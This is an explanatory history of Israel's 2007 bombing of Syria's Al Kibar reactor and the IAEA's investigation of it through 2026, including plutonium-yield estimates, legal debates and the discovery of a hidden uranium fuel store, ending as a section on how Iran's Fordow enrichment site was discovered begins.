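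Jeffrey Lewis questioned the reasoning in Arms Control Wonk's *Revisiting Bush's Decision on Al Kibar* (2011). He did not see why the agencies' failure to find a reprocessing plant should reassure anyone, since Syria might have hidden one. He argued that if there was a time to strike the reactor, it was before the reactor started. Lewis wondered whether officials had some unpublished reason to think that Syria could not get fuel. If they did, they were probably wrong. *Secret Syrian nuclear reactor on brink of creating atomic bomb materials* (Ben-David, 2026) reports that in 2026 inspectors found uranium fuel rods hidden behind walls and in narrow passages at another Syrian site.

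On 12 July, Bush told his advisers that he would send an envoy to Assad with an ultimatum to begin dismantling the reactor under the supervision of the five permanent members of the Security Council. The next morning he called the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, and described the plan as diplomacy "backed by the threat of force". He also offered to send Rice to Israel for a joint press conference.

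Olmert refused on the spot, saying that Israel could not live with a Syrian reactor and would act if the United States did not. Abrams, who was listening in the Oval Office, had expected him to ask for a day to think.

Olmert would have preferred the United States to bomb the reactor. *When Israel Destroyed Syria's Nuclear Reactor* (Wertman 2022), which is based partly on interviews with Olmert, reports that he thought Syria would not dare retaliate against the United States and that Iran would take the strike as a warning. Most of the Israeli general staff thought Israel should confront Syria itself. Bush remembered Olmert asking him during the July call to bomb the reactor, but Abrams disputes this. Wertman places the request in an April call, and Makovsky writes that Olmert pressed for an American strike while visiting Washington on 19 June, so Bush may have merged several conversations.

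Olmert objected to diplomacy mainly because he expected Assad to agree to talks, argue over the terms of inspection and finish the reactor in the meantime. Hayden favored an ultimatum, but he also thought that diplomacy alone would lead to endless stalling. Exposing the reactor would also have taken away Israel's advantage of surprise. Abrams repeatedly pointed out that once Assad knew others had found the reactor, he could put a kindergarten next to it. Assad could also bring in anti-aircraft weapons.

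These arguments are stronger against open-ended diplomacy than against the short ultimatum that Hayden describes. The eight weeks between the telephone call and the attack left enough time for a deadline of a few days or weeks. But Assad could have used even a short delay to move civilians to the site or load the fuel, which would have protected the reactor better than any missile battery. Hayden says the ultimatum also depended on Israel's permission to publish its photographs, which Meir Dagan, the head of the Mossad, would not give.

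Participants still disagree about whether Bush approved the Israeli attack. Olmert says Bush promised that the United States would not get in Israel's way. Abrams writes that the Israelis neither sought nor received "a green or red light". In a passage of his memoir reproduced in *Gates on the Israeli Tail's Attempt to Wag the Dog in 2007* (Lobe, 2014), Gates complains of Bush's "green light to Olmert" but also writes that Israel attacked after the Americans had asked it not to. Both statements could be true if Bush said what he preferred but threatened no penalty. Bush accepted Olmert's refusal calmly, told his staff to drop the diplomatic plans and ordered complete silence. Abrams still wonders whether Bush had wanted this outcome all along.

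### Why the fuel set the deadline

Fresh uranium fuel is only weakly radioactive. Once a reactor is running, fission fills the fuel with much more dangerous substances, such as iodine-131 and caesium-137, and a bomb that breaks open the core can scatter them. Al Kibar stood about 900 yards from the Euphrates. According to Wertman, Israel's atomic energy committee estimated that contamination from an attack on a running reactor would endanger millions of people. Israel's generals wanted to strike by September or October 2007, before the reactor was loaded with fuel and early enough that any war would come before winter.

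Ehud Barak, who became defense minister in June, agreed that Israel had to destroy the reactor but wanted to wait. He thought the army needed more time to prepare for a war with Syria, and he disliked both plans he saw. The quiet plan might leave the reactor standing, and the plan that was certain to destroy it would probably start a war. He argued that Israel could still bomb the reactor safely soon after it started running.

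The physics partly supports Barak. Caesium-137 builds up roughly in proportion to running time, so a new reactor contains little of it. Al Kibar would also have had less than 1 percent of the thermal power of the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl. But iodine-131, which has a half-life of eight days, reaches more than 90 percent of its maximum within a month of steady running, so the safe period would have been short. Olmert replied that the world would blame Israel for failing to act before the reactor started running.

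The argument was also personal. A commission was due to report on Olmert's conduct of the Lebanon war, and he suspected Barak of waiting for the report to bring him down so that Barak could take credit for the strike. Amos Yadlin, the head of military intelligence, also thought Barak had ulterior motives. The air force commander, Eliezer Shkedi, found it hard to believe that a former prime minister would put his political ambitions ahead of such a threat.

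### How much plutonium, and how soon?

Reprocessing aside, a rough calculation shows how long Syria would have needed to make enough plutonium for a bomb:

25 MW × 365 days × 0.80 × 0.9 g per megawatt-day ≈ 6,570 g, or about 6.6 kg a year.

That is about four-fifths of the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg, which the reactor would have reached after almost 15 months.

The reactor's power is the best supported of the three inputs. The IAEA estimated in 2011 that the core had 843 fuel channels and could have produced 25 MW of heat "or higher", and that the river pumps could have cooled a 25 MW reactor.

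The figure of 0.9 g per megawatt-day is a rule of thumb for reactors of this type, but it is easy to check. Each fission releases about 200 million electronvolts, so one megawatt-day requires about 2.7 × 10²¹ fissions. If each fission led to one new plutonium atom, the yield would be about 1.07 g, so 0.9 g means about 0.84 plutonium atoms per fission. A uranium-235 nucleus releases about 2.4 neutrons when it splits, and one of them must cause the next fission. Uranium-238 could plausibly absorb 0.84 of the remaining 1.4, while the rest escape or are absorbed by other materials in the core.

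The running time is the weakest input, because the reactor never ran and the 80 percent figure is an assumption. The yield would fall to 4.9 kg a year if the reactor ran 60 percent of the time, and would reach only 8.2 kg if it ran all year.

In 2008, Hayden said the reactor would probably have produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs in its first year, according to The New York Sun's *CIA Chief Says Syria Reactor Could Make Two Bombs*. The calculated amount would be enough for one bomb, because the significant quantity allows for manufacturing losses and the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg. Syria would have needed a design using little more than 3 kg per bomb, or a more powerful reactor, to make two.

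In the summer of 2007, a Syrian bomb was well over a year away, and Syria still had to extract the plutonium and build a warhead. Bush could reasonably say that the danger was not imminent, while Olmert could reasonably say that Israel had to act within weeks because it would soon be impossible to bomb the reactor without releasing radiation. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said in September 2026 that the reactor had been "almost completed" when Israel destroyed it.

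### The strike

The security cabinet, which must approve any military action that could lead to war, met repeatedly in August. At one meeting, Barak ordered a general to stop reading out the army's recommendation to attack, so Olmert took the notes and read them himself. On 4 September the Israeli embassy in Washington reported that an American journalist was asking about a reactor in Syria. The cabinet met the next day, fearing that the story would break, and approved the strike with one abstention. Olmert, Barak and the foreign minister, Tzipi Livni, chose to strike that night.

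Four F-15s and four F-16s flew north along the Mediterranean coast, then east along the Syrian-Turkish border, while Israel jammed Syria's air defenses. Shortly before one in the morning on 6 September, the pilots reported that they had dropped 17 tons of explosives on the reactor. Olmert called Bush, who was in Australia, and told him that "something that existed doesn't exist anymore". Makovsky estimates that the attack killed between ten and about three dozen workers.

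### Why Israel said nothing

When Israel planned the attack, it also planned to stay silent afterwards, so that Assad would feel less pressure to retaliate. Dagan reasoned that Assad preferred to avoid fighting Israel directly, as he had in the 2006 war. If Assad retaliated, he would have to explain what Israel had bombed, and so admit that he had broken his treaty obligations and hidden a reactor even from Russia, his ally. But if Israel boasted about the attack, Assad's own public and his allies might expect him to respond. Psychologists who had profiled Assad for the Israeli army gave similar advice, and Israeli officials spoke of leaving him a "zone of denial".

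The CIA's analysts agreed that Assad feared humiliation, but they had been thinking about an open American attack. Dagan's plan depended on keeping the humiliation private, so Israel chose the smaller of two air force plans and ordered its pilots not to shoot down Syrian aircraft unless they interfered with the mission.

Syria announced that its air defenses had driven off Israeli planes and that the planes had dropped munitions on deserted land without causing damage. Three weeks later, Assad told the BBC that Israel had hit an unused military building. He reserved the right to retaliate, though not necessarily "bomb for bomb". Syria put its mobile missiles on high alert after the attack but never fired them, according to American cables that Ynet cites.

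Hayden later said that Dagan had been right about Assad and his own analysts had been wrong. But one case cannot show that the silence restrained Assad. He had avoided war with Israel the year before and would have expected to lose one. He also did nothing when the United States publicly described the reactor seven months later, although the pressure on him to respond had probably faded by then.

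Israel needed a lot of cooperation to keep the strike secret. It asked Egypt and Jordan to make no public statements, and Olmert flew to Moscow to brief the Russians. In Washington, Cheney wanted to reveal North Korea's part in the project. Rice argued for honoring Israel's request for secrecy, partly to prevent a war and partly to protect her talks with North Korea, and Bush sided with her.

Because both governments said so little, others guessed at the reason for the strike. The Forward's *Syrian Airspace* listed theories that Israel had been testing Syrian air defenses, scouting a route to Iran or bombing weapons meant for Hezbollah. EBSCO's *Israeli Air Raid on Syria, September 6, 2007* (2021) reports that as late as February 2008, the journalist Seymour Hersh wrote in the New Yorker that there was no evidence of nuclear activity at the site. Members of the congressional intelligence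 committees were angry that the administration had not briefed them.

The United States ended its silence in April 2008. By then the CIA had concluded that Assad would not go to war. Hayden says the administration was also about to make a nuclear agreement with North Korea, which had helped build the reactor, and so had to inform Congress. The CIA showed a video about the reactor to senators and journalists. Hayden remembers Israel objecting fiercely, while Makovsky writes that Olmert relented when Bush asked to brief certain members of Congress. Olmert may have agreed to a briefing but not to publishing the photographs.

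Israel did not acknowledge the attack until 21 March 2018. Before then, Israeli journalists usually attributed their reports on it to foreign sources. The secrecy hurt Olmert politically. Makovsky, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Fmr JPost editor*, thinks publicizing the attack could have revived Olmert's career in 2007. The journalist Ronen Bergman, quoted in the same article, thinks Israel acknowledged the attack partly to send a message about what it does when others leave it on its own. By 2018, Assad had been fighting a civil war for seven years, and Israel had less reason to spare him embarrassment.

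### Was the attack legal?

The UN Charter bars states from using force against one another unless the Security Council authorizes it or they are defending themselves against an armed attack. Many lawyers also accept force against an attack that is about to happen. Attacking an unfueled reactor that was more than a year from producing enough plutonium for a bomb does not easily fit either form of self-defense. Bush raised a version of this problem when he told Olmert he could not justify attacking "a sovereign nation" without firmer intelligence.

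Israel followed the Begin doctrine, named after the prime minister who ordered the bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Under it, Israel will not let an enemy in the region acquire nuclear weapons, because once an attack is imminent, it is too late to prevent. Abrams and colleagues add that Syria could have legally built a civilian reactor under IAEA supervision but chose to break its treaty instead. They also note that conclusive evidence of secret weapons work has usually come too late to be useful.

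Syria's violation strengthens the political case for the attack more than the legal one. It gave the IAEA's Board and the UN Security Council grounds to act, but the UN Charter still protects a state from attack after it breaks its safeguards agreement.

Governments did little to test whether the attack on Al Kibar was lawful. The Security Council had condemned Israel for attacking Osirak, but the attack on Al Kibar drew no international condemnation (Scheinmann 2017, *Ten Years Ago, Israel Stopped Bashar al-Assad's Syria*). This is weak evidence that other governments thought it lawful, because Israel had not admitted the attack and Syria denied that there had been anything important to hit. A state that claims self-defense must report its action to the Security Council at once, which Israel could not do while keeping the attack secret.

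### Did it set a bad precedent?

Gates worried that Bush had set a precedent by letting Olmert have his way over Syria. In 2008, Israel asked the United States for military equipment that would help it strike Iran's nuclear sites. Gates writes that the precedent made him "very apprehensive", and he urged Bush to refuse. He argued that agreeing would leave vital American interests to a foreign government that had already ignored American wishes once. Cheney replied that if the United States would not stop Iran itself, it should enable Israel to do so.

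Olmert's own view was closer to Gates's than one might expect. He told Makovsky in 2012 that "each case must be examined separately," and he opposed a unilateral Israeli attack on Iran. *A Surprise Out of Zion?* (Bass 2015), a RAND study of four Israeli decisions to strike, partly defends how Olmert handled Washington. Israel strained relations far more in 1956 and 1981, when it surprised the Americans, than in 1967 and 2007, when it consulted them first. Consulting them in 2007 limited their anger even though it did not win their consent.

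A broader worry is that other states could follow Israel's example and bomb a site based on their own secret evidence. Two governments had checked the evidence on Al Kibar, and inspectors eventually confirmed it. But acting on secret evidence is still unsafe. Eight years earlier, the tunnels that US analysts had suspected at Kumchang-ri turned out to be empty. If the United States had bombed them in secret, it might never have learned that its analysts were wrong.

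### Should Israel have told the inspectors?

The IAEA itself made this objection in its May 2011 report. It regretted that nobody had given it information about the site "in a timely manner" and that Israel had used force before the agency could establish the facts, as was its job under Syria's safeguards agreement.

Abrams had already answered this in the White House debate. He thought Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director general, acted more like a diplomat than an inspector and would seek a deal with Syria, while Russia protected Assad in the Security Council. He expected the United States to still be in the same talks five years later. Syria's later behavior makes this more credible, since it allowed one visit to the site, in June 2008, and then refused further access for years. But Israel had destroyed the reactor by then. Syria might have responded differently to an inspection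 request in July 2007, when the building was still standing and American bombers were available, but nobody made one.

Abrams's argument also applies only before the attack. Afterward, Israel no longer needed surprise, and its remaining reason for not telling the inspectors was to avoid provoking Assad. Syria had cleared and levelled the site by the end of October 2007, but the agency's director general did not report the allegation to the Board until 2 June 2008, almost nine months after the bombing.

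## What happened to the proof after Al Kibar was bombed?

Within seven weeks of the Israeli strike, Syria had carried off or buried most of the physical evidence at Al Kibar. The IAEA had to work from what was left, and did not conclude until May 2011 that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor. Its inspectors first saw the reactor's fuel in August 2026, after a new Syrian government told them about a hidden store.

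### Seven weeks of clearing

Inspectors can still get good evidence from a bombed reactor by measuring and sampling the surviving pieces of its shielding and steel. But in September 2007 only Syria had access to the ruins, because nobody had told the IAEA what they were.

According to the IAEA's May 2011 report, Syria first removed a significant part of the equipment and material, covering sections of the ruin as it did so. It then demolished and buried the rest. Syria later admitted to inspectors that it had removed some equipment that still worked.

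The attack briefly made the building easier to identify, because the bombs broke open the outer shell that had disguised the reactor hall. Two governments later gave the IAEA pictures of the interior taken during that time, and the agency bought a radar image of the ruin from the same period. After Syria buried the ruin, these images were the best record of the inside apart from the photographs that the Mossad had copied.

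### The visit of June 2008

Inspectors reached the site in June 2008, about eight months after Syria levelled it. Syria told them the building had been connected with missiles. It also said the site could not have held a reactor, because the area lacked reliable electricity and Syria did not have enough trained people or treated water.

The inspectors took environmental samples, which pick up particles too small to see. A laboratory can analyse a single particle, so it can often detect traces left after a clean-up that removes everything visible. The samples from Al Kibar contained graphite, stainless steel and a significant number of uranium particles. The uranium had the natural mix of isotopes, but someone had processed it, so it had not come from the local soil.

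Syria said the uranium came from the Israeli missiles. Some armies do use uranium in armor-piercing weapons because it is very dense, but they normally use depleted uranium, a byproduct of enrichment that contains less uranium-235 than the particles from Al Kibar did. The IAEA also considered the shape of the particles and their distribution over the site. A uranium projectile burns when it hits something hard and leaves fine oxide dust around the point of impact. The agency saw only "a low probability" that munitions had left these particles or that they had drifted in through the air.

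The Mossad had copied its photographs from the computer of Ibrahim Othman, who still headed Syria's Atomic Energy Commission in February 2009. Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* (2026) recounts that he rejected the IAEA's conclusion about the uranium that month and denied that inspectors had found graphite. Syria could have supported his account by showing the IAEA the rubble and the remains of the missiles. The IAEA asked repeatedly to see both, but Syria had shown it neither by 2011. Israel, which knew what its weapons contained, also gave the IAEA no additional information.

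The uranium was also hard to reconcile with the American account. The IAEA had heard that the reactor was not yet running and that Syria had put no nuclear material into it. If so, the site should have contained no processed uranium. In 2011 the agency could not determine where the particles came from. Its 2026 finding that Syria had made reactor fuel domestically suggests that workers or equipment carried dust from the fuel plant to the reactor, but this remains a guess.

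The other traces were weaker evidence. A reactor needs graphite that is almost free of boron, which absorbs neutrons, but the graphite particles were too small to test for purity. The types of steel found were suitable for a reactor but also have other uses.

### From a cleared site to "very likely"

The IAEA reaches conclusions without absolute proof. Its 2011 report cites a principle from the early years of safeguards, which holds that the agency must draw "reasonable" inferences from all the information it has because it cannot be certain that a state is complying.

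The agency estimated the building's size from commercial satellite images taken from 2001 to 2007, allowing for the considerable part that lay underground, and found it comparable to the reactor at Yongbyon. Many industrial buildings are that size, but the pictures of the ruin also showed a cylindrical radiation shield, a containment structure, shielded spaces for heat exchangers and a spent fuel pool, which a missile workshop would not need. The agency had to trust that the two governments had given it genuine pictures, though its own radar image matched the pictures as far as its resolution allowed.

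Inspectors could check the water supply in person. A reactor that produces 25 MW of heat has to pass that heat on to the river, and the flow it needs depends on how much the water may warm up. For a rise of 10°C:

25,000,000 W ÷ (4,186 J per kg per °C × 10°C) ≈ 600 kg per second

This flow would fill an Olympic swimming pool about every 70 minutes. The IAEA judged that the river pumps could move enough water to cool a 25 MW reactor, and that a missile building would not have needed them.

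Syria replied that the pumps supplied a civilian water treatment plant about five kilometers to the east. But before the strike, the pumps fed the building through the cooling pipes that American officials had described in 2008, and had no connection to the treatment plant. That layout was the one a reactor needs. After the strike, Syria removed sections of the return pipe and laid a large new one to the treatment plant. A government might sensibly reuse idle pumps, but the new pipe also made Syria's explanation look true.

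The agency was also unconvinced by Syria's other explanations. The Institute for Science and International Security (2009), a private research group in Washington, had summarized what Syria said about its purchases.

| Subject | Syria's explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Large orders of graphite | For the steel industry | Syria supplied no supporting documents |
| Barite, a mineral that helps concrete block radiation | For radiotherapy rooms in hospitals | Shipping papers gave the use as acid filtration; the Atomic Energy Commission stopped the deliveries after the strike |
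| Electricity | Too scarce and unreliable for a reactor | Buried high-voltage equipment; all the river pumps running in June 2008 |
| The building | Related to missiles | Unsuitable shape, materials, openings and hatches |

Any one of these facts could have an innocent explanation. Hospitals need shielding, and steelworks use graphite. The IAEA's case was strong because a reactor would explain all of the facts, while Syria needed a separate explanation for each and did not document any of them.

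### The inspection the IAEA never requested

Syria refused the IAEA a second visit to Al Kibar. It also kept inspectors out of three other sites that, according to member states, had served the reactor. NTI's *Syria Nuclear Chronology* (2021) places them near Masyaf, Marj as-Sultan and Iskandariyah. The Carnegie Endowment (March 2011), a foreign policy research institute, discussed a newly public appraisal that Syria may have used Marj as-Sultan to turn uranium oxide into a fluorine compound, a step in making metal fuel. The IAEA had not passed this information on to its Board.

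The IAEA could have demanded access through a special inspection. The Institute for Science and International Security called for one in 2010 and 2011, according to report titles in its *Syria* index. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) reported in June that Washington had urged Yukiya Amano, the agency's director general since late 2009, to request one, but he had not. Instead, he looked for other evidence to corroborate the American intelligence, then accepted its conclusion.

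Amano probably thought he had little to gain from a special inspection. At Al Kibar, inspectors would have found cleared ground. Syria had known of the agency's interest in the other three sites for almost three years, long enough to empty them. Syria might also have refused the inspection, as North Korea did in 1993, and a divided Board would then have had to decide how to respond.

Syria had also become more helpful on a smaller matter. In 2008 and 2009, inspectors found particles of undeclared uranium at its small research reactor. Syria first gave explanations that the samples did not support, then admitted to unreported experiments with yellowcake, a concentrate of uranium ore, from a pilot plant at Homs. It let inspectors into the Homs plant on 1 April 2011, and their results did not contradict its revised account. The Institute had argued in February that an agreement on Homs was not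 enough for Syria to avoid a special inspection. But the director general had just gained access to one site, which would have made it harder for him to justify a confrontation over the others.

There was a good case for asking anyway. A refusal would have been a clear breach, however anyone read the satellite images. If Syria had agreed, inspectors could have sampled the three sites 13 years earlier than they did. They might still have missed the fuel, which was found in 2026 at a site the agency had not known about, although Syria may have moved it there in the meantime.

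### The vote in June 2011

Amano's report gave the Board enough to act on without an inspection. On 9 June 2011, the Board found by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions, that Syria had not complied with its safeguards agreement, and reported the matter to the UN Security Council. Russia and China voted against. Either could veto a Security Council resolution, so action there was unlikely, and the Council took none.

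Russia argued that a building that no longer existed could not threaten international peace. That was reasonable as far as the reactor went, but it didn't account for the fuel. If Syria had copied the reactor at Yongbyon, it needed about 50 tonnes of uranium to fill the core, and inspectors had not seen any of it.

When Syria's civil war began, the IAEA had no firm information about where the fuel was, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013). A newspaper had found it suspicious that a large orchard near Marj as-Sultan was disappearing, but the Carnegie author knew of no one who had clearly identified fuel rods there before the war. In 2015, as Islamic State advanced through Syria, the Institute published another report on the unresolved nuclear questions. Nobody could be sure who would control the fuel, or whether it was still in the country.

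### Samples, threats and a letter

The first new physical evidence came from samples that Assad let inspectors take at the three related sites in 2024, while he was still in power. Arms Control Today's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025) reports that inspectors found a significant number of processed natural uranium particles at one of the sites. Some of the particles were consistent with the conversion of ore concentrate into uranium oxide.

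Some accounts say these samples came from Al Kibar itself. However, the IAEA's current director general, Rafael Grossi, was still asking for help to return there when he met Syria's new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, in June 2025, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Finds Uranium Traces in Syria Linked to Site Bombed by Israel*. Sharaa promised full transparency and gave the agency unrestricted access.

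Israel and the United States were already watching another place, which they called "Site 99". Axios' *Scoop*, published on 10 August 2026, gives the fullest account of the bargaining over it, mostly from unnamed officials. The Israelis believed Assad's government had stored nuclear material from the reactor project at the site. Soon after Assad fell, Israel bombed the entrances to keep people out.

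Israel then told Washington it would not tolerate nuclear material remaining at the site. Israeli officials said they had threatened to bomb the site again if Syria failed to remove the material or tried to reach it, though an American official said Israel was never close to bombing it. The United States preferred to win the cooperation of Syria's new government. When the Americans raised the subject, Syrian officials said they had not known the site held nuclear material.

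In the summer of 2026, Israel detected movement around the site. It suspected that Syria was trying to get at the material, perhaps with Turkey's help. The United States asked Israel not to act and brought in the IAEA. On 17 July, Syria wrote to the agency to disclose a site and invite inspectors to verify any nuclear material there.

*Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (Davenport, 2026) reports that Grossi called this a "courageous decision". Syria made it under an Israeli threat and after American prompting, so it is hard to know what the new government would have done on its own. It mattered more to the inspectors that the material was intact, because another air strike could have buried it and left them to argue over particles again.

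The Algemeiner's *Turning a Page on Syria's Proliferation Past* treats it as unclear whether Site 99 was the place that Syria declared. But the dates fit well, since Axios reports that Syria and the IAEA signed an agreement about Site 99 about three weeks before 10 August, which would be within days of the letter.

American officials told Axios that the material included yellowcake and that they hoped the IAEA would remove it by the end of the year. But on 18 August, Grossi and the Syrian foreign minister, Asaad al-Shaibani, announced that it would stay in Syrian custody under IAEA safeguards. *Syria admits holding nuclear material, refuses handover* (Ben Ari, 2026) describes this as a reversal by Damascus. Grossi also said that the store contained uranium metal, according to Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026), and that he had visited a separate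 location with large quantities of graphite.

### What was behind the walls

The IAEA told its member states on 1 September that it had verified about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, with 55 tonnes in fuel rods and the rest in scrap and waste (Zappei, 2026, *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'*). According to ABC News, Grossi told reporters that inspectors had torn down walls to reach the metal and found "boxes scattered all over the place." The inspectors then installed cameras.

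Yellowcake would have shown only that Syria had a supply of uranium. To turn yellowcake into fuel for this kind of reactor, a plant purifies it into uranium oxide, converts the oxide into uranium tetrafluoride and reduces that to metal. Workers then shape the metal into rods and seal them in a metal casing called cladding. The particles from 2024 fit the first step, and the suspicions about Marj as-Sultan in 2011 concerned the second. The rods in the store were already clad, so Syria had finished fuel. The IAEA report that Murphy saw confirms that Syria made the fuel on its own territory.

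This filled one of the largest gaps in the intelligence of 2007, when the American agencies did not know where Syria would get its fuel. The 55 tonnes were enough to load the whole reactor, with a little to spare. Fuel in a reactor of this type can give roughly 600 megawatt-days of heat per tonne before the operator replaces it. At 0.9 g of plutonium per megawatt-day, a core of 50 tonnes would yield:

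50 t × 600 megawatt-days per tonne × 0.9 g ≈ 27,000 g, or 27 kg

That is a little over three significant quantities. A 25 MW reactor running 80 percent of the time would take about four years to produce it, though Syria could have taken fuel out earlier to get its first 8 kg.

The store was easy to hide, partly because uranium metal is so dense. Melted into a single block, 73 tonnes would take up less than four cubic meters. Rods in boxes need more room, but a few sealed passages would hold them. Natural uranium is also only weakly radioactive, so it is very hard to detect from outside a building. Even the reactor, which needed a large hall and a river, took American agencies years to recognize.

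Israel had chosen not to deal with this problem. Amos Yadlin, who headed its military intelligence in 2007, said in August 2026 that the planners had focused on the main reactor building. They reasoned that any uranium in Syria would lose its value once the reactor was gone. For Syria's own bomb program, they were largely right. Nobody can make a nuclear weapon directly from natural uranium, and Syria would have had to build another reactor while several intelligence services were looking for one.

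Even after the strike, another country with a suitable reactor could have used the fuel, and North Korea had one at Yongbyon. Logan Mintz of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to secure nuclear material, told the Associated Press that a covert weapons program could process such uranium into plutonium. The American official who spoke to Axios mentioned a "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives, though natural uranium would make a poor one. Syria turned out to still have the fuel, but the IAEA could not account for it for 19 years after the strike.

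Inspectors also found proof at Al Kibar itself. When they returned on 29 August, excavation had uncovered part of the cooling system, which they confirmed was consistent with a nuclear reactor's. Syria had buried the remains in 2007, which hid them but also preserved some of them. The IAEA could now drop the words "very likely" and list Al Kibar as a reactor under construction.

IAEA inspectors identified the purpose of each of the three related sites, according to the Associated Press. One was for processing uranium or making fuel, and another was for storing construction material. The third had stored material on its way to or from Al Kibar, and was also the planned site for reprocessing.

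### Closing the file

Syria's new government gave the agency design information for the reactor, the fuel plant and the store, along with accounts of the uranium. Assad's government should have done this years earlier. On 9 September 2026 the Board considered a resolution from Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Jordan and Morocco to close the case. In her statement *Syria*, Farrey (2026), speaking for Britain, supported removing Syria from the Board's regular agenda but said that "there remains a wider story to be told". She asked for further reports on where the uranium came from, and hoped that Syria would bring an Additional Protocol into force.

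Syria's known source of uranium, a pilot plant at Homs, was far too small to have supplied the whole store. Inspectors who visited the plant in 2004 saw hundreds of kilograms of yellowcake, and the store held at least 80 times as much uranium. Syria must have bought the rest abroad or produced it in secret.

It is also unclear how close Syria was to being able to extract plutonium. A plan for reprocessing does not show that Syria had a working plant, and the Algemeiner asks whether North Korea was helping with this step too. On 19 August, inspectors visited two more locations and found no nuclear material or equipment, but the IAEA was still waiting for its sample results when it reported in September.

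Some of the people who could answer these questions have died or left Syria. An Israeli sniper killed Muhammad Suleiman, the general who ran the project, at a resort on the Syrian coast less than two months after the inspectors' visit in 2008. Othman left Syria after Assad fell. Al Majalla cites a former director of Syria's military research center as saying in August 2026 that North Korea had provided the most important part of the expertise and design. The journalist Ronen Bergman claims that Iran paid for the reactor, but neither the IAEA nor the United States has confirmed this.

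The future of the uranium is also undecided. Shaibani suggested that Syria might use it in a civilian nuclear program, but ordinary power plants do not run on natural uranium metal. Mintz proposed sending it to another country that could turn it into a more stable, more widely used form. Grossi said the decision was Syria's, and that the agency only needed to know where the material was "until the last gram".

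AFP's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026) notes that the IAEA has no mandate to investigate North Korea's part in the project. A UN panel of experts used to track North Korea's illicit exports, but Russia vetoed its renewal in 2024. Pescali's *The UN buried Syria's nuclear noncompliance* (2026) points out that when the Board closed the case, no UN panel was left to pursue the suppliers.

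## How was Fordow discovered, and why was it kept secret until September 2009?

Western intelligence agencies noticed the site near Qom in 2006, but American officials were not highly confident that it was an enrichment plant until early 2009. The United States, Britain and France kept it secret for several more months while they assembled evidence that the IAEA and other governments would accept. Iran's letter to the IAEA on 21 September 2009 forced them to reveal the site before they had decided when to do so.

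### Three years of watching

After Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz became public in 2002, Western agencies expected Iran to build a second one in secret. An official explained why in the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), the transcript of a 25 September session with reporters. IAEA inspectors would notice if Iran began making weapon material at Natanz, and if Iran expelled them, everyone would assume it was seeking a weapon. Iran's obvious option was another underground plant that the inspectors didn't know about.

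The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group that had helped expose Natanz, identified the right area in December 2005, when it announced that the Revolutionary Guards were digging tunnels at Qom for a nuclear facility. The Sunday Times recalled this in a report reprinted in the USAF Counterproliferation Center's *CPC Outreach Journal* (2009). But the group wanted to bring down Iran's government, so other governments could not act on its word alone.

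The CIA became interested in 2006, when Iran moved an anti-aircraft battery to the mountain, according to TIME's *CIA Knew About Iran's Secret Nuclear Plant Long Before Disclosure*. Syria had avoided this mistake at Al Kibar by leaving the reactor undefended. The battery suggested that Iran was building something valuable, but analysts disagreed about what it was. Roland Jacquard, a security consultant in Paris, told TIME that some thought the site had to be nuclear, while others warned that it could be a decoy to distract the West from a plant elsewhere.

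Satellite images could not settle whether the site was nuclear, because Iran has many military tunnels. In *Qom Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Site in Iran May Have Been Re-purposed*, Brannan (2009) studied commercial images from 2004, 2005 and 2009 and concluded that the tunnels had probably begun as an ordinary military facility, and that Iran's Atomic Energy Organization had taken them over some time after March 2005. Iran also said it had converted a military site, but dated the start of work on the plant to 2007. FDD (2019), a monograph based on documents from Iran's nuclear archive, concludes that Iran's account was false.

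A human source seems to have been crucial. The Irish Times' *Executed British mole was key to eliminating any doubts* (2023), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that Western agencies thought the site was used for military storage until Britain learned otherwise from Alireza Akbari, a former deputy defense minister of Iran. In April 2008 a senior British intelligence official flew to Tel Aviv to share the information with Israel. Yoni Koren, then chief of staff to Israel's defense minister, recalled that "the information about Fordo shocked us." Britain has never confirmed that Akbari was its spy, and his family denies it.

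Leon Panetta, who became CIA director in early 2009, told TIME that his agency spent the following months seeking better intelligence and running covert operations in the area. Jacquard says that information from infiltrated Iranian computers also helped. In the spring, the agencies detected Iran moving sensitive equipment into the tunnels. By then they knew a good deal about the design, and inspectors later found that the building matched what they knew.

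### How early did they know?

One of the officials who briefed reporters in 2009 claimed that the United States had information "from the very beginning" that Iran intended the site for centrifuges, and had only been waiting for construction to progress. This is hard to reconcile with the later report that the agencies first thought it was a storage site, unless "the beginning" meant when they first connected the tunnels with enrichment.

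The journalist Gareth Porter reported another reason for doubt in Common Dreams (2009). He cited an intelligence source who had read the full, secret version of the US agencies' 2007 estimate of Iran's nuclear program and said it discussed the importance of secret enrichment but mentioned no evidence of a second plant. This fits better with the account in which the decisive information arrived in 2008, though the agencies may have kept such a sensitive lead out of a widely read document.

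Fordow raised a question about the 2007 estimate, which had judged with moderate confidence that Iran's nuclear weapons program was still halted in mid-2007. In *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed*, Crail notes that the estimate counted secret enrichment work as part of such a program. Yet American officials said Iran had begun building Fordow before March 2007. In the U.S. government's *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility*, dated 25 September 2009, the intelligence agencies replied that the plant did not "in and of itself" contradict their estimate. They also thought that the civilian Atomic Energy Organization was in charge of the plant, although it stood on a Revolutionary Guard base.

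As with Al Kibar, the agencies were more certain about what the building was than about how Iran would use it. They had high confidence that it was an enrichment plant, but the written answers about its purpose stated only that Iran could use it for centrifuge research or configure it to make weapon-grade uranium. The argument that it was meant for weapons rested largely on its secrecy and its small size. Natanz, which Iran said was for reactor fuel, had room for 54,000 centrifuges, 18 times as many as Fordow.

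### The case for waiting

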